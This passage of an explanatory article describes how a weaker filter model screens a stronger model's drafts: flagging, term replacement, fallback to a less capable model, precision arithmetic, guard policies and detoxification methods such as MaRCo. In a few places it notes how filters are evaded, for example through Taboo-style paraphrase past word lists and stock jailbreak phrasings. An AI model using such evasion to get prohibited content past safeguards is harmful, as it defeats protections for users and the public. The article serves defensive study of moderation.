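# Using a weaker language model to filter a stronger model's output: replacing suspect terms and flagging prohibited content

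## What the arrangement is and why it is used

Companies that offer a language model to the public often add a second, weaker model to check its output. The stronger model (the main model) drafts an answer, and the weaker one (the filter model) reads the draft. Depending on what the filter model finds, the system sends the draft unchanged, sends an edited version, or withholds it. Companies use this arrangement to keep personal data, abuse and dangerous instructions from reaching readers.

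The idea is older than the current systems. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (Kucharavy, Schillaci and colleagues, 2023) lists three ways to keep unwanted text out of a model's answers: further training, extra instructions placed before the user's prompt, and separate classifiers ("critics") that force the model to back up and try again when its text goes wrong. The survey also mentions a variant in which a second copy of the main model critiques the first copy's answers, and the system censors them accordingly. The critic in that variant is as strong as the model it checks, but much current practice uses a far smaller model instead. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) write in *HaloGuard 2.0*, a report on their own company's filter, that most production systems now use one guard model to check requests and another to check answers. Guard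 models are filter models that label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy.

### What can happen to a draft

Suppose that a health-information service uses a large main model, which writes three drafts. The first, the patient draft, summarises a letter that a user pasted in and repeats a patient's name. The second, the history draft, answers a question about the history of psychiatric hospitals and quotes a slur from a document of the time. The third, the instructions draft, contains only ordinary words but amounts to instructions that the service's policy prohibits.

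In many designs the filter model only labels or scores a draft, and the surrounding software acts on the result. Lenin and colleagues leave the choice of action to the application, which can stop the answer partway, replace the rest with something safe, or let it finish and send it for review.

The filter's most common action is to pass the draft unchanged. On a health service, nearly every draft should pass. The history draft should too, if the policy allows quotation, because the slur it quotes is evidence of how people spoke about patients, and the account would be worse without it.

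A second possibility is to change the draft. In the patient draft, the software can replace the name with a placeholder and leave every other word alone, or a smaller model can rewrite the whole answer. Services often run separate systems to find names and to judge content, but *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a family of small models that do both. One such model could pick out the patient's name and also label the instructions draft as unsafe.

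Replacing words would not repair the instructions draft, so the filter model flags it and the service withholds it. The reader then usually gets a refusal, which can include useful information. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Bielik Guard*, designed their Polish-language filter so that a flag for self-harm can lead to a crisis helpline number, because they think a person in that state needs support rather than silence.

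The last action is to flag and fall back, meaning that a different and less capable model answers instead. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), "smaller, automated AI systems" detect when a user asks Fable 5 for a restricted biology task or when the model produces a harmful output. The request then goes to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so less useful to someone with bad intentions. A harmless user flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though a weaker one. This makes a filter that flags too much easier to tolerate, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 it narrowed the filter, and in its own tests biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

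According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, users can turn off the automatic switch. A flag then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model. For Fable 5, the checks also cover everything the model reads, so Anthropic warns that a web page or a file can trigger a block even if the user typed nothing objectionable. In the health service example, the pasted letter could trigger a block in the same way.

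### How weak is weak?

"Weak" here means less capable than the main model on tasks in general. The filter model is usually also smaller and cheaper to run. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. HaloGuard 2.0 has 0.8 billion parameters and the smallest Bielik Guard has 124 million, while the largest main model used in the experiments for Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026), another safety system, has 122 billion.

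A model of this size could not have written the health service's answers. It may still be good at the narrow job of labelling them. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained a filter of 395 million parameters that gives a label straight away, and compared it with guards that first write out a chain of reasoning. The small filter matched a reasoning guard built on a much larger model, on average over public benchmarks, although it reads at most 512 tokens, which is a few hundred words. Na's own reading is partly that the benchmarks may be too easy to reward reasoning. *GLiNER Guard* is a useful check on enthusiasm here, because its developers, who have a small model to promote, concede that large guards keep an advantage in judging answers, in transfer between languages and in ambiguous cases that need longer context. Judging answers is exactly the job in question. (Whether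 a weaker model can in principle judge what a stronger one writes is a separate argument, for later.)

### Why a separate, small filter

The first consideration is how much computation a filter adds to every answer. Most of its work is reading, and a model can read a whole text in one pass but needs a new pass for each token it writes. The appendix of *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on its early filters, measures this work by counting the tokens each filter would read and write for 1,000 real exchanges from Claude.ai. The request filter read the request and wrote one token, while the answer filter read the answer and wrote none because an added component turned its internal state directly into a score.

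Even so, the early version increased computation by 23.7% and refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, according to a second-hand summary of Anthropic's figures in *Exstill* (2026). The same summary gives later figures of about 1% of compute and refusals of 0.05% of harmless queries. The saving disappears if the filter is itself large. *PGuard* reports serving costs of up to 2.7 times the original when a second large guard model runs beside the main one.

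Speed matters because people watch answers appear on the screen. Lenin and colleagues report that their filter takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer when checking 64 answers at once on one H100, a data-centre chip. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a filter for Singapore's mix of languages and slang, checks a few hundred tokens a second on a single ordinary processor.

The policy, the written list of what the service prohibits and allows, also changes far more often than anyone would want to retrain a large model. When Anthropic decided that its biology filter was too broad, it rewrote the filter's rules, produced new training examples from them and retrained the filter, without needing to retrain the main model. Some filters do not even need retraining, because they take the operator's policy as text each time they check something. *DIESEL* (Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues, 2024) similarly uses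 a plain list of unwanted concepts, such as "violence and violent crimes", which a content moderator without technical training can edit. A helper model an order of magnitude smaller than the main model compares candidate continuations with the list, and the system favours those less similar to it. DIESEL is a borderline case, though, because it steers the main model's choice of the next token and so needs access to the token probabilities.

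Many operators have no such access. They rent the main model through an interface that accepts and returns text, and a filter that needs only the finished text works there without the developer's cooperation. This may be the most durable reason for using an external filter. On cost alone, monitors that sit inside the main model and reuse its computations are serious competition for a small external filter. One such monitor is *PGuard*, and its developers report that it adds 3.6% to serving cost on text and is about as accurate as a strong external guard. But it has to read the main model's internal layers, which the health service cannot see because it rents the model.

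### What it is not

Training the main model to refuse is a separate measure that changes the model itself, and a service can combine it with a filter. Anthropic's developer documentation distinguishes the two. Filter blocks and model refusals are reported under the same heading, but an additional field identifies the filter responsible for a block.

Checking the user's request is not enough either. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a harmless question about the toxicity of pesticides whose answer, several paragraphs in, starts describing how to make one. Conversely, a request for arson techniques can get a safe answer about how investigators examine fires.

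The arrangement also differs from the similar-sounding weak-to-strong training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned strong models on labels produced by weak models, to test whether the strong models would outperform the weak ones. A filter model acts only on the main model's output and does not train it.

### Counting the mistakes

A filter raises a false alarm when it flags a harmless text, and it makes a miss when it lets a prohibited one through. Research papers usually call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives". It would be a false alarm if the health service withheld the history draft, and a miss if it sent out the instructions draft. The patient draft fits this scheme less well, because a filter can find the name and still spoil the sentence around it.

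The counts below come from a hypothetical example in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns defences against deceptive attacks. The same arithmetic applies to 100,000 drafts from a health service, of which 1,000 are prohibited.

| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 900 (caught) | 100 (misses) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 990 (false alarms) | 98,010 (rightly passed) | 99,000 |
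| Total | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

Four quantities follow from the table:

- The miss rate is the share of prohibited texts that the filter passes, 100 out of 1,000, or 10%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, 990 out of 99,000, or 1%.
- Prevalence is the share of all texts that are prohibited, again 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are prohibited, 900 out of 1,890, or 47.6%.

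So a filter that catches nine prohibited drafts in ten and wrongly flags only one harmless draft in a hundred is still wrong in more than half of its flags. Harmless drafts are so numerous that 1% of them outweighs nearly all of the prohibited ones. With *p* for prevalence, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the general rule is

precision = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

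*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated images, applies the same rule to two detectors. At 1% prevalence, the better detector has a precision of 57%. The other has a false-alarm rate 9.4 times as high and a precision of 13%.

A filter's precision depends on how common prohibited content is in the traffic it screens, so a figure measured in one setting is hard to apply to another. If only one draft in a thousand is prohibited, the precision of the filter in the table drops to about 8%, and a false-alarm rate ten times lower would raise it to 47%. Test sets can make precision look higher because they contain a larger share of harmful texts than real traffic does. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety filter, reports that 43.7% of the texts in one of its test sets are harmful, against a few percent in real traffic. With that share of harmful texts,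 the same filter in the table would have a precision of almost 99%.

In practice, evaluators often cannot fill in the whole table. Wróbel and colleagues ran seven filters over 3,000 random prompts from Polish users, not over answers. The corrected version of their smallest filter flagged 85 prompts (2.83%), of which 66 were flagged correctly and 19 were false alarms, a precision of 77.65%. They report a false positive rate of 0.63%, but they divide the 19 false alarms by all 3,000 prompts, whereas the usual definition divides by the harmless ones only. The difference is tiny when so few prompts are harmful, but it would be substantial on a test set where half the texts were. The number of harmful prompts the filter missed is unknown, because the annotators read only prompts that at least one filter had flagged.

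## Suspect terms and prohibited content

An operator can ask a filter to look for particular words or to judge what a text means. A suspect term is a word or phrase whose presence makes a text worth checking, though the text may turn out to be allowed. The health service's history draft, for example, contains a slur but breaks no rule. Prohibited content is text whose meaning or use breaks the policy, and it may contain no suspect terms. The service's instructions draft breaks a rule without using any word that anyone would think to list.

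Under most policies, a suspect term is only a reason to look more closely at the text. But a policy can also prohibit the term itself. A storytelling app for six-year-olds may ban swear words in any context, and a working password is a leak wherever it appears. In these cases, finding the term is enough to establish a violation, so the filter can simply check the output against a list.

### The terms filters look for

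For each common kind of suspect term, the table gives a harmless text that contains one and a text that could break a policy without containing any. The examples are invented.

| Kind of term | Harmless text with such a term | Possible breach without one |
|---|---|---|
| Slurs and profanity | A dog breeder's note about a bitch and her puppies | A polite argument for barring a group of people from schools |
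| Violence | A review of a comedian who "killed" last night | "I know which bus your daughter takes" |
| Sex and drugs | A leaflet on breast screening | A price list for "party favours" |
| Pathogens, toxins and chemicals | Advice on keeping salmonella out of a kitchen | Laboratory instructions that call the organism "the sample" |
| Computer attacks | A report on a satellite's payload | A friendly e-mail asking a colleague to confirm his login |
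| Personal data and secrets | The telephone number of a crisis helpline | A description that fits only one person in a village |
| Politically restricted words | A school timeline that names a banned party | A satire that names nobody and that everyone understands |
| Material unsuitable for children | A sex-education page for teenagers | A cheerful dare to climb onto the roof |

Violent words appear so often in ordinary speech that developers train filters on harmless uses of them. For *BingoGuard*, a filter from Salesforce, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) had a language model write harmless requests containing words like "kill" and "eliminate", including one about a programmer who killed a hanging process. They added these requests to the training data because such examples reduce false alarms.

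No list could hold every name and telephone number, so software has to recognise personal data by their form or their place in the sentence. The next section covers what the software then does with the data.

Whether a political term is suspect depends on the country and the moment, and even its meaning is hard to judge. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests filters that read pictures, sound and video as well as text. Four of the best filters averaged 90% accuracy on plainly unsafe matters such as fraud and other illegal activity, but 55% on a mixed group of sensitive topics that includes ethics and politics. To judge whether material is unsuitable for children, a filter also needs to know the reader's age. The sex-education page in the table suits a fifteen-year-old and perhaps not a child of six, and the filter can't determine from the text which of them is reading.

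### How a word list is made

Moderators can write a word list from experience, or statistics can pick the words. Muhaimin and Mastorakis (2025), in *Helping Large Language Models Protect Themselves*, describe the statistical route. They started from a public collection of 14,500 harmful prompts and removed common words such as "the" and "is", along with everyday words that they had picked by hand from safe prompts. They scored the remaining words by TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency. In its usual form, the score of a word *w* in a text *d* is

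tf-idf(*w*, *d*) = tf(*w*, *d*) × log(*N* / df(*w*))

where tf counts how often the word occurs in the text, *N* is the number of texts, and df is the number of texts that contain the word. A word scores high if it is frequent in one text and rare in the rest of the collection.

This formula ignores which texts are harmful. Mutual information takes that into account, and Muhaimin and Mastorakis used it for the final choice. The textbook definition is

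*I*(*W*; *C*) = Σ *P*(*w*, *c*) log₂ [ *P*(*w*, *c*) / ( *P*(*w*) *P*(*c*) ) ]

Here *W* records whether a prompt contains the word, *C* records whether the prompt is harmful or harmless, and the sum runs over the four combinations. The result, in bits, measures how much knowing *W* reduces uncertainty about *C*. It is zero if the word is equally common in harmful and harmless prompts.

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 training prompts are harmful, and that "bomb" occurs in 40 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. The formula gives "bomb" a score of about 0.015 bits, where one bit would be enough to determine the label. A word that occurs in only four prompts, all of them harmful, gets 0.004 bits. Ranking words by this score therefore favours common, ambiguous words over rare ones that occur only in harmful prompts. The score is also symmetrical, so a word that occurs in 10 harmful prompts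 and 40 harmless ones gets the same score as "bomb", and somebody has to check whether each word indicates a harmful or a harmless prompt.

Muhaimin and Mastorakis's final list has 550 words, including "bomb", "terrorism", "suicide", "revenge" and "shooting", which are all common in newspapers. In the invented sample, 80% of the prompts with "bomb" are harmful, but so are half of all the prompts. If only 1% of prompts were harmful, and the word were as common as before within both harmful and harmless prompts, only about 4% of the prompts with "bomb" would be harmful, by the formula for precision in the previous section.

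When a prompt contains a listed word, Muhaimin and Mastorakis's system sends it on for further analysis instead of rejecting it. This analysis includes a language model that classifies the prompt as safe or malicious. They report that the word list, pattern rules and classifier together detected 98.71% of malicious prompts, so this figure doesn't show how well the list works alone.

The list was built for prompts and would probably do worse on answers, because answers tend to repeat the subject of the question even when they are harmless. The refusal "I can't help you build a bomb" contains "bomb", and a message giving the number of a suicide helpline contains "suicide".

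Like lists of suspect words, pattern rules can flag harmless text. To catch encoded instructions, Muhaimin and Mastorakis also look for strings that resemble hexadecimal, a way of writing data with the digits and the letters a to f. Their rule matches any such string with an even number of characters and at least eight of them, so it matches the date 20261007 and Fabaceae, the botanical name of the bean family.

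The opposite problem is that people can express a meaning without the listed words, and a longer list does not solve it. In the party game Taboo, a player describes a target word without using a set of forbidden words, and the others guess it. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two language models play the game with 194 Italian cards. In one version, the software computed the stems of the forbidden words and blocked every matching word fragment before the model began to write, which also ruled out inflected and derived forms. Under this ban, Google's small Gemma 3 model kept to the rules on 98.5% of the cards, compared with 34.0% when nobody told it which words to avoid.

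The target words remained about as easy to guess from the descriptions as before. Candussio and colleagues had models guess each word, and counted a success if the beginning of the word was among the ten continuations the guesser rated most likely. The success rate was broadly stable across the methods of forbidding words. A second version of the ban waited for a complete forbidden word, then made the model go back and choose another. Its success rate was higher than when a prompt simply told the model what to avoid (17.0% against 11.3%, with Gemma both describing and guessing). These rates are low, and Candussio and colleagues call the models weak guessers. The study is therefore good evidence that a ban removes little of the meaning, but it doesn't establish how clear the descriptions were in the first place.

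The ban blocked every fragment that matched a forbidden stem, so it also sometimes ruled out innocent words that began the same way. Candussio and colleagues tried the second version for this reason. Ordinary drafts aren't written to evade a word list, but a user who wants prohibited instructions can ask the main model for the kind of paraphrase that wins at Taboo.

### Written policies

A guard model works from a list of prohibited subjects instead of prohibited words. The best-known list is probably the one for Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model from 2024. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, defamation, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm, sexual content, elections, and code interpreter abuse. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the first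 13 come from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and Meta added code interpreter abuse for models that can run programs.

The guard takes the user's request as input, with or without the main model's answer. According to *Llama Guard*, a documentation page for software that runs the guard, it then outputs either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that the text violates. If the input includes both the request and the answer, the guard classifies the answer in the context of the request.

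A category's name can be a poor guide to what it covers. QCRI's *LLaMA Guard 4*, which describes the list for the successor model, defines "Elections" as factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes, such as the time or place of voting. The category therefore covers a wrong voting date but not political opinion, such as a furious attack on a candidate. A health service exists largely to give "Specialized advice", so its operator would want to drop or rewrite that category. Meta lets operators do this by putting their own category descriptions in the prompt. Meta's list has no category for swearing, whereas profanity is one of the 11 topics in BingoGuard's policy, so the same swear word can break BingoGuard's policy but not Meta's.

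A list of prohibited subjects also doesn't specify how harmful a text must be to be prohibited. Yin and colleagues therefore grade answers. For each topic they define a safe level 0 and four levels of harm, based on considerations such as whether the answer informs or incites, targets one person or a whole group, and warns against the act or approves of it. On invasion of privacy, answers at all four harmful levels could use much the same vocabulary, but a level 1 answer discusses the subject, level 2 gives general instructions, level 3 gives detailed ones, and level 4 gives instructions that a reader can act on at once.

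On a test set of 988 graded answers, Llama Guard 3 caught 10.2% at level 1, 46.4% at level 2, and about three quarters at levels 3 and 4. BingoGuard caught only 19.3% at level 1 but more than 95% at levels 3 and 4. The low figures at level 1 partly reflect a disagreement about policy. Yin and colleagues suspect that other policies count level 1 answers as safe, and they left these answers out when they trained their own filter to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. Their human annotators did not fully agree on the levels either, with a kappa of 0.53 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is complete agreement).

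Operators differ in what content they prohibit. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, note that the social network X permits consensual adult content if the user labels it, while some Reddit communities want posts that suit a general audience. To test how guards handle these differences, they collected 2,000 requests and 2,000 answers. Human annotators, helped by a language model, sorted them into five tiers from benign to extreme. A strict operator allows only the benign tier, a moderate one also allows the next tier, and a loose one allows the lowest three.

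Ding and colleagues score each guard by F1, which combines precision with the share of prohibited texts caught. With *m* again for the miss rate,

F1 = 2 × precision × (1 − *m*) / (precision + 1 − *m*)

Even with each open guard's threshold adjusted separately for each kind of operator, the guards performed unevenly across policies. On requests, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard scored 83.0 under the strict policy and 67.1 under the loose one, a drop of about 16 points (the reported headline figure of 19.2% is the relative drop). On answers, it did worst under the strict policy, scoring 69.2 against 81.2 under the moderate one.

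F1 on requests falls partly because the prohibited share of the texts shrinks from 50% under the strict policy to 25% under the loose one, since half of the texts are benign and the other four tiers are equally large. This lowers F1 even if the filter's miss rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. The results of WildGuard, an open guard model from 2024, depend more on the choice of threshold. Its F1 on answers was 66.67 under the strict policy and 54.55 under the moderate one, exactly what a filter would score by flagging every text. Under the loose policy it scored 74.61, where flagging everything would score only 40, so it could tell serious answers from mild ones. The threshold used there would also have scored above 54.55 under the moderate policy, but the procedure for choosing a threshold on a separate validation set did not select it.

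FlexGuard, the filter that Ding and colleagues built in response, gives each text a severity score from 0 to 100 and lets the operator set the cut-off. Its worst result across the three policies was 78.3 on requests and 75.8 on answers. Its results were steadier across policies, though on answers under the strict policy it beat BingoGuard by only about a point.

### Hard cases

The word "coke" can mean a soft drink, a fuel made from coal, or cocaine. A filter that reads the whole sentence can usually identify the meaning, but the meaning alone does not determine whether the text is allowed. Suppose the health service's main model summarises two letters, one about a patient who drinks two litres of coke a day and the other about a patient who uses coke at weekends. Only the second summary refers to cocaine, but both should pass because the doctor needs to know either fact. After identifying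 the meaning, the filter must also determine how the text uses the word, because the policy applies to that use.

The meaning of a quoted slur is clear, but it may be unclear whose word it is. The historian who wrote the history draft's source material mentions the slur to report how people spoke, and does not use it against anyone. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether models can distinguish between offensive wording, an author's harmful intention, and instructions that a reader could follow. They wrote a separate rule for each. The rule on wording explicitly excused mild, joking or quoted words unless they were severe, repeated or dominant. Four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, applied one rule at a time.

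The models flagged too many comments because of their wording. On a set of comments from news sites, they caught between 83% and 94% of those that broke the rule on wording, but they flagged so many others that only 57% to 63% of their decisions were correct. Under the rule on intention, GPT-5.2 caught a third of the breaches in the same comments and Gemini caught a quarter. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because the "correct" labels came from a formula applied to another model's scores, those of GPT-4.1. When five people labelled a sample under the rule on wording, pairs of them agreed only 70% of the time on average, and their majority verdict matched the formula in 82% of cases.

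In one of their examples, a user who wants to avoid piracy websites asks which ones to avoid most. Llama 3.1 flagged the question under the rule on instructions. Zhang and colleagues count this as a mistake triggered by the word "piracy", since the question contains no instructions. They are right about the question, but a full answer would be a list of piracy websites, which a reader could use either to avoid the sites or to find them. A filter that reads only the main model's output would have to judge that list without knowing why the user wanted it.

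*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) illustrates both kinds of error with two sentences that contain no slurs. They come from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about groups of people that human raters scored for toxicity. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B flagged the harmless sentence, in which someone recalls that coming out to their parents was the hardest and most freeing thing they ever did. OLMo 2 7B did not flag the harmful one, "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools". Gemma 2 9B classified both correctly.

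A list of slurs would pass both sentences, and a list of identity terms would flag both, so either list would be wrong about one of them. Hu chose the sentences as illustrations, and they don't show how often such errors happen. The models are small, older, general-purpose models that were not trained as guards. Llama's flag is especially weak evidence about the sentence on coming out, because Llama flagged 85% of the harmless texts in Hu's tests.

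Wang and colleagues tested for the same overreaction on a larger scale, in 15 models, eight of them dedicated guards. They collected stock phrases from known attempts to trick models, such as a request to list the steps of an activity shown in a picture. None of these phrases contains a suspect term in the usual sense. They paired each phrase at random with a harmless picture, sound recording or video. On average, the models flagged 46% of the pairs with pictures, 29% with sound and 39% with video. Because the test used requests rather than answers, the rates may not apply to an output filter, but they suggest that guards learn suspect phrasings as well as suspect words.

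Extra training as a guard can increase false alarms. When Wang and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni on safety data, it caught more attacks, but its false-alarm rate on the harmless pictures rose from 25% to 47%. Two guards named OmniGuard flagged no more than 9% of the harmless pairs in any of the three groups, but they caught only 5% and 8% of the cases in a test where a harmless text and a harmless picture become unsafe only in combination.

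### The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

In biology, a request's meaning can be as ambiguous as its words. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Somebody planning harm could ask for help with the same steps, and would know how to make the request look like ordinary research. The difference is the user's purpose, which the text may not reveal.

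Anthropic blocks content by subject. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked nearly all of biology. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. It says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Anthropic says the filter deliberately blocks biology content that is clearly harmful, content that is dual-use (serving both good and bad purposes), and a safety margin of content that is very likely harmless but close to the line. At launch, this margin covered nearly all of biology. The update that Anthropic announced on 7 August made it much narrower. The new rules give detailed exemptions for harmless uses, and Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on them. Questions about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology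 should now mostly get through, and doctors and nurses should get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain restricted, so a toxicologist's ordinary working question can still go to Opus 5. Anthropic intends this result and does not count it as a false alarm.

The filter checks every request and everything else Fable 5 reads. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, this includes stored memory, files, search results and material from connected services. The filter also checks the answer, and the page has billing rules for answers that a filter stops midway.

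Anthropic's main figure for the update, a fall of about 85% in biology-related fallbacks, does not separate false alarms from deserved fallbacks. Suppose the old filter caused 1,000 fallbacks, of which 100 were deserved, and the new one causes 150, an 85% fall. The new filter may still catch all 100 dangerous requests and have cut false alarms from 900 to 50, or it may catch only 60 and let the other 40 through.

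Choosing between them requires the miss rate, which neither the announcement nor the help page gives. Anthropic says it verified that the new filter would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use content, which leaves room for some misses. It does not publish a false-positive rate there either. The only information on the help page is that, as of September 2026, biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates. Anthropic charges for refusals in these categories even if the block comes before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks, so a user whom the filter flags by mistake may have to pay for the refusal.

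Whether a biology question is prohibited also depends on which model receives it. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5.5 a biology filter similar to Fable 5's, and flagged questions go to Opus 5. Opus 5 has no such fallback for biology, because Anthropic considers it less capable of the long research tasks that could lead to serious harm. A virologist's question can therefore be blocked on Opus 5.5 even though Opus 5 would answer it. Organisations doing legitimate life-science research can apply to a verification programme for access to Anthropic's most capable models with more permissive biology safeguards.

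## Replacing a term inside an answer

A filter that replaces a term changes one span of the main model's draft, usually a word or short phrase, and leaves the rest unchanged. It finds the span, chooses a substitute, and checks that the sentence still means the same thing. A plain find-and-replace rule skips the check, so it often produces absurd sentences.

A word list is the simplest way to find the term to replace, but a classifier can also find terms that nobody listed. *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* (Tillmann, Trivedi and Bhattacharjee, 2024) describes a small IBM classifier that scores sentences from 0 to 1. It gives "Those people are shamelessly bad indeed" a score of 0.61. The classifier's attention weights, which record how much each piece of a word contributes to the result, are highest for "shame". Replacing "shamelessly" with "very" lowers the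 score to 0.36, below a cut-off of 0.5. Some word has the highest weight even in a harmless sentence, so the weights are useful only after the score has shown that there is a problem.

The substitute can be of four kinds. These examples are invented:

| Substitute | Before | After | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | Mrs Novak takes captopril | [PATIENT] takes captopril | Who the patient is |
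| Neutral synonym | He called the rule idiotic | He called the rule unwise | How strongly he put it |
| More general term | She takes captopril | She takes a blood-pressure drug | Which drug it is |
| Deletion | The bloody form is six pages long | The form is six pages long | The writer's irritation |

Only the placeholder shows the reader that something is missing.

An example from Tillmann and colleagues shows why the check matters. They had a language model propose words for a gap in a sentence about how an ethnic group smells, then added a harmlessness score to each word's log-likelihood. An obscenity was the likeliest word, at −1.08, but its harmlessness score was only 0.16, for a total of −0.92. "Roses" had a log-likelihood of −1.41 and a harmlessness score of 0.86, so it ranked first with a total of −0.55. This may be acceptable for steering a model that is still writing, but in a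 finished text the replacement would turn an insult into a compliment, and the sentence would still generalise about a whole people.

### CondBERT, ParaGeDi and MaRCo

Most research on replacing terms comes from text detoxification, the task of making a rude text civil while keeping its content. The texts are nearly always short comments written by people rather than answers from language models, so the results only partly apply to an output filter.

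*Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (Dale, Voronov et al., 2021) introduced two methods that later work used as baselines. CondBERT replaces individual words. It masks those with a high toxicity weight, as learned by a simple classifier, and BERT, an early language model trained to fill gaps, proposes inoffensive synonyms, which can be several words long. ParaGeDi paraphrases the entire sentence. As a paraphrasing model writes, a smaller model estimates how typical each possible next word is of toxic and of civil text, and the system shifts the paraphraser's choice towards the civil words. This is closer than CondBERT to the approach of models such as Aligner, which rewrite a whole answer.

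CondBERT gives each word the same toxicity weight in every sentence. Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo*, instead located toxic words by comparing two language models. Both are copies of BART-base, a gap-filling model with 139 million parameters. They further trained one copy, the expert, on a million harmless reader comments and the other, the anti-expert, on 100,000 openly toxic ones.

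To test a word, the system hides it, and each copy gives a probability for every word that could fill the gap. If the two sets of probabilities are similar, the position is probably innocent. If the anti-expert expects an insult there and the expert does not, the position is suspect. With *P*⁺ for the expert's probabilities and *P*⁻ for the anti-expert's, the distance between them is

*d* = ½ Σ *P*⁺(*x*) ln [ *P*⁺(*x*) / *P*⁻(*x*) ] + ½ Σ *P*⁻(*x*) ln [ *P*⁻(*x*) / *P*⁺(*x*) ]

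where the sums run over all words *x* in the vocabulary. (Hallinan and colleagues call this the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The formula they print is the Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged over both directions, which is a different quantity.) The system divides each distance by the sentence's mean distance and masks every word whose result exceeds 1.2.

To fill the gaps, MaRCo uses an unaltered third copy of BART, the base model, which sees the original sentence and tends to reproduce it. The expert and the anti-expert see only the version with gaps. Each model gives every candidate word a raw score, *z* for the base model, *z*⁺ for the expert and *z*⁻ for the anti-expert, and the system combines them:

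score(*x*) = *z*(*x*) + *α*₁*z*⁺(*x*) − *α*₂*z*⁻(*x*)

The softmax function then turns the combined scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the sum of the results. In the published settings, *α*₁ is 1.5 and *α*₂ is between 4.25 and 5, so the anti-expert's scores count about three times as much as the expert's. If the expert and anti-expert give nearly the same scores to the candidates for a masked word, the base model's scores determine the choice and the original word goes back in.

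### One sentence, worked through

Take the sentence "The stupid form has six pages." All the model outputs below are invented, and the vocabulary has shrunk to three words. With "stupid" hidden, the expert and the anti-expert give these probabilities:

| Candidate | Expert | Anti-expert | Base model's score | Combined score | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.10 | 0.80 | 9.0 | 6.5 | 0.6% |
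| confusing | 0.40 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 11.4 | 84% |
| long | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 16% |

The formula for *d* gives 1.26 at this position. If the other five words have distances of 0.10, 0.20, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, the mean of all six is 0.30. The distance for "stupid" is then 4.2 times the mean, which is above the limit of 1.2. The next highest distance, for "form", is only 0.67 times the mean, so that word stays.

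For the gap, let the raw scores of the expert and the anti-expert be the natural logarithms of their probabilities, with weights of 1.5 and 4.25. The combined score of "confusing" is 3.0 + 1.5 × (−0.92) − 4.25 × (−2.30), or 11.4. The base model on its own would have put "stupid" back with a probability above 99%. (The real system also flattens the base model's scores first, which this example leaves out.)

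The result, "The confusing form has six pages," is civil and grammatical, but the writer never said the form was confusing. MaRCo has no separate step that would catch this.

MaRCo's published output contains worse cases. "Your brother is such a girl!" became "Your brother is such a great guy!", and "no fats no fems", the kind of line found in dating profiles, became "no fats no additives". In another example, MaRCo removed the word "black" from a complaint about living among many black people, so it became a complaint about living among many people.

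On average, MaRCo did well for its time. On quotations from a blog about microaggressions (slights that often contain no rude word), it lowered the mean toxicity score from 0.272 to 0.141, compared with 0.148 for CondBERT and 0.172 for ParaGeDi. The margin over CondBERT is small, and the scoring tool, Perspective API, was trained on the same collection of comments as MaRCo's expert and anti-expert. The human ratings are better evidence. Across three datasets, raters judged MaRCo's version the less toxic one 2.2 times as often as they did CondBERT's.

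### Measuring a replacement

Researchers usually score detoxification on whether the new text is less toxic, keeps the original meaning, and is fluent. Each measure is easy to satisfy alone. An empty reply is not toxic, an unchanged copy keeps the meaning, and a stock phrase is fluent.

The shared task that Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* therefore multiplies the three. A shared task is a competition in which every team works on the same data, here 600 toxic sentences in each of 15 languages. For *n* sentences, the joint score is

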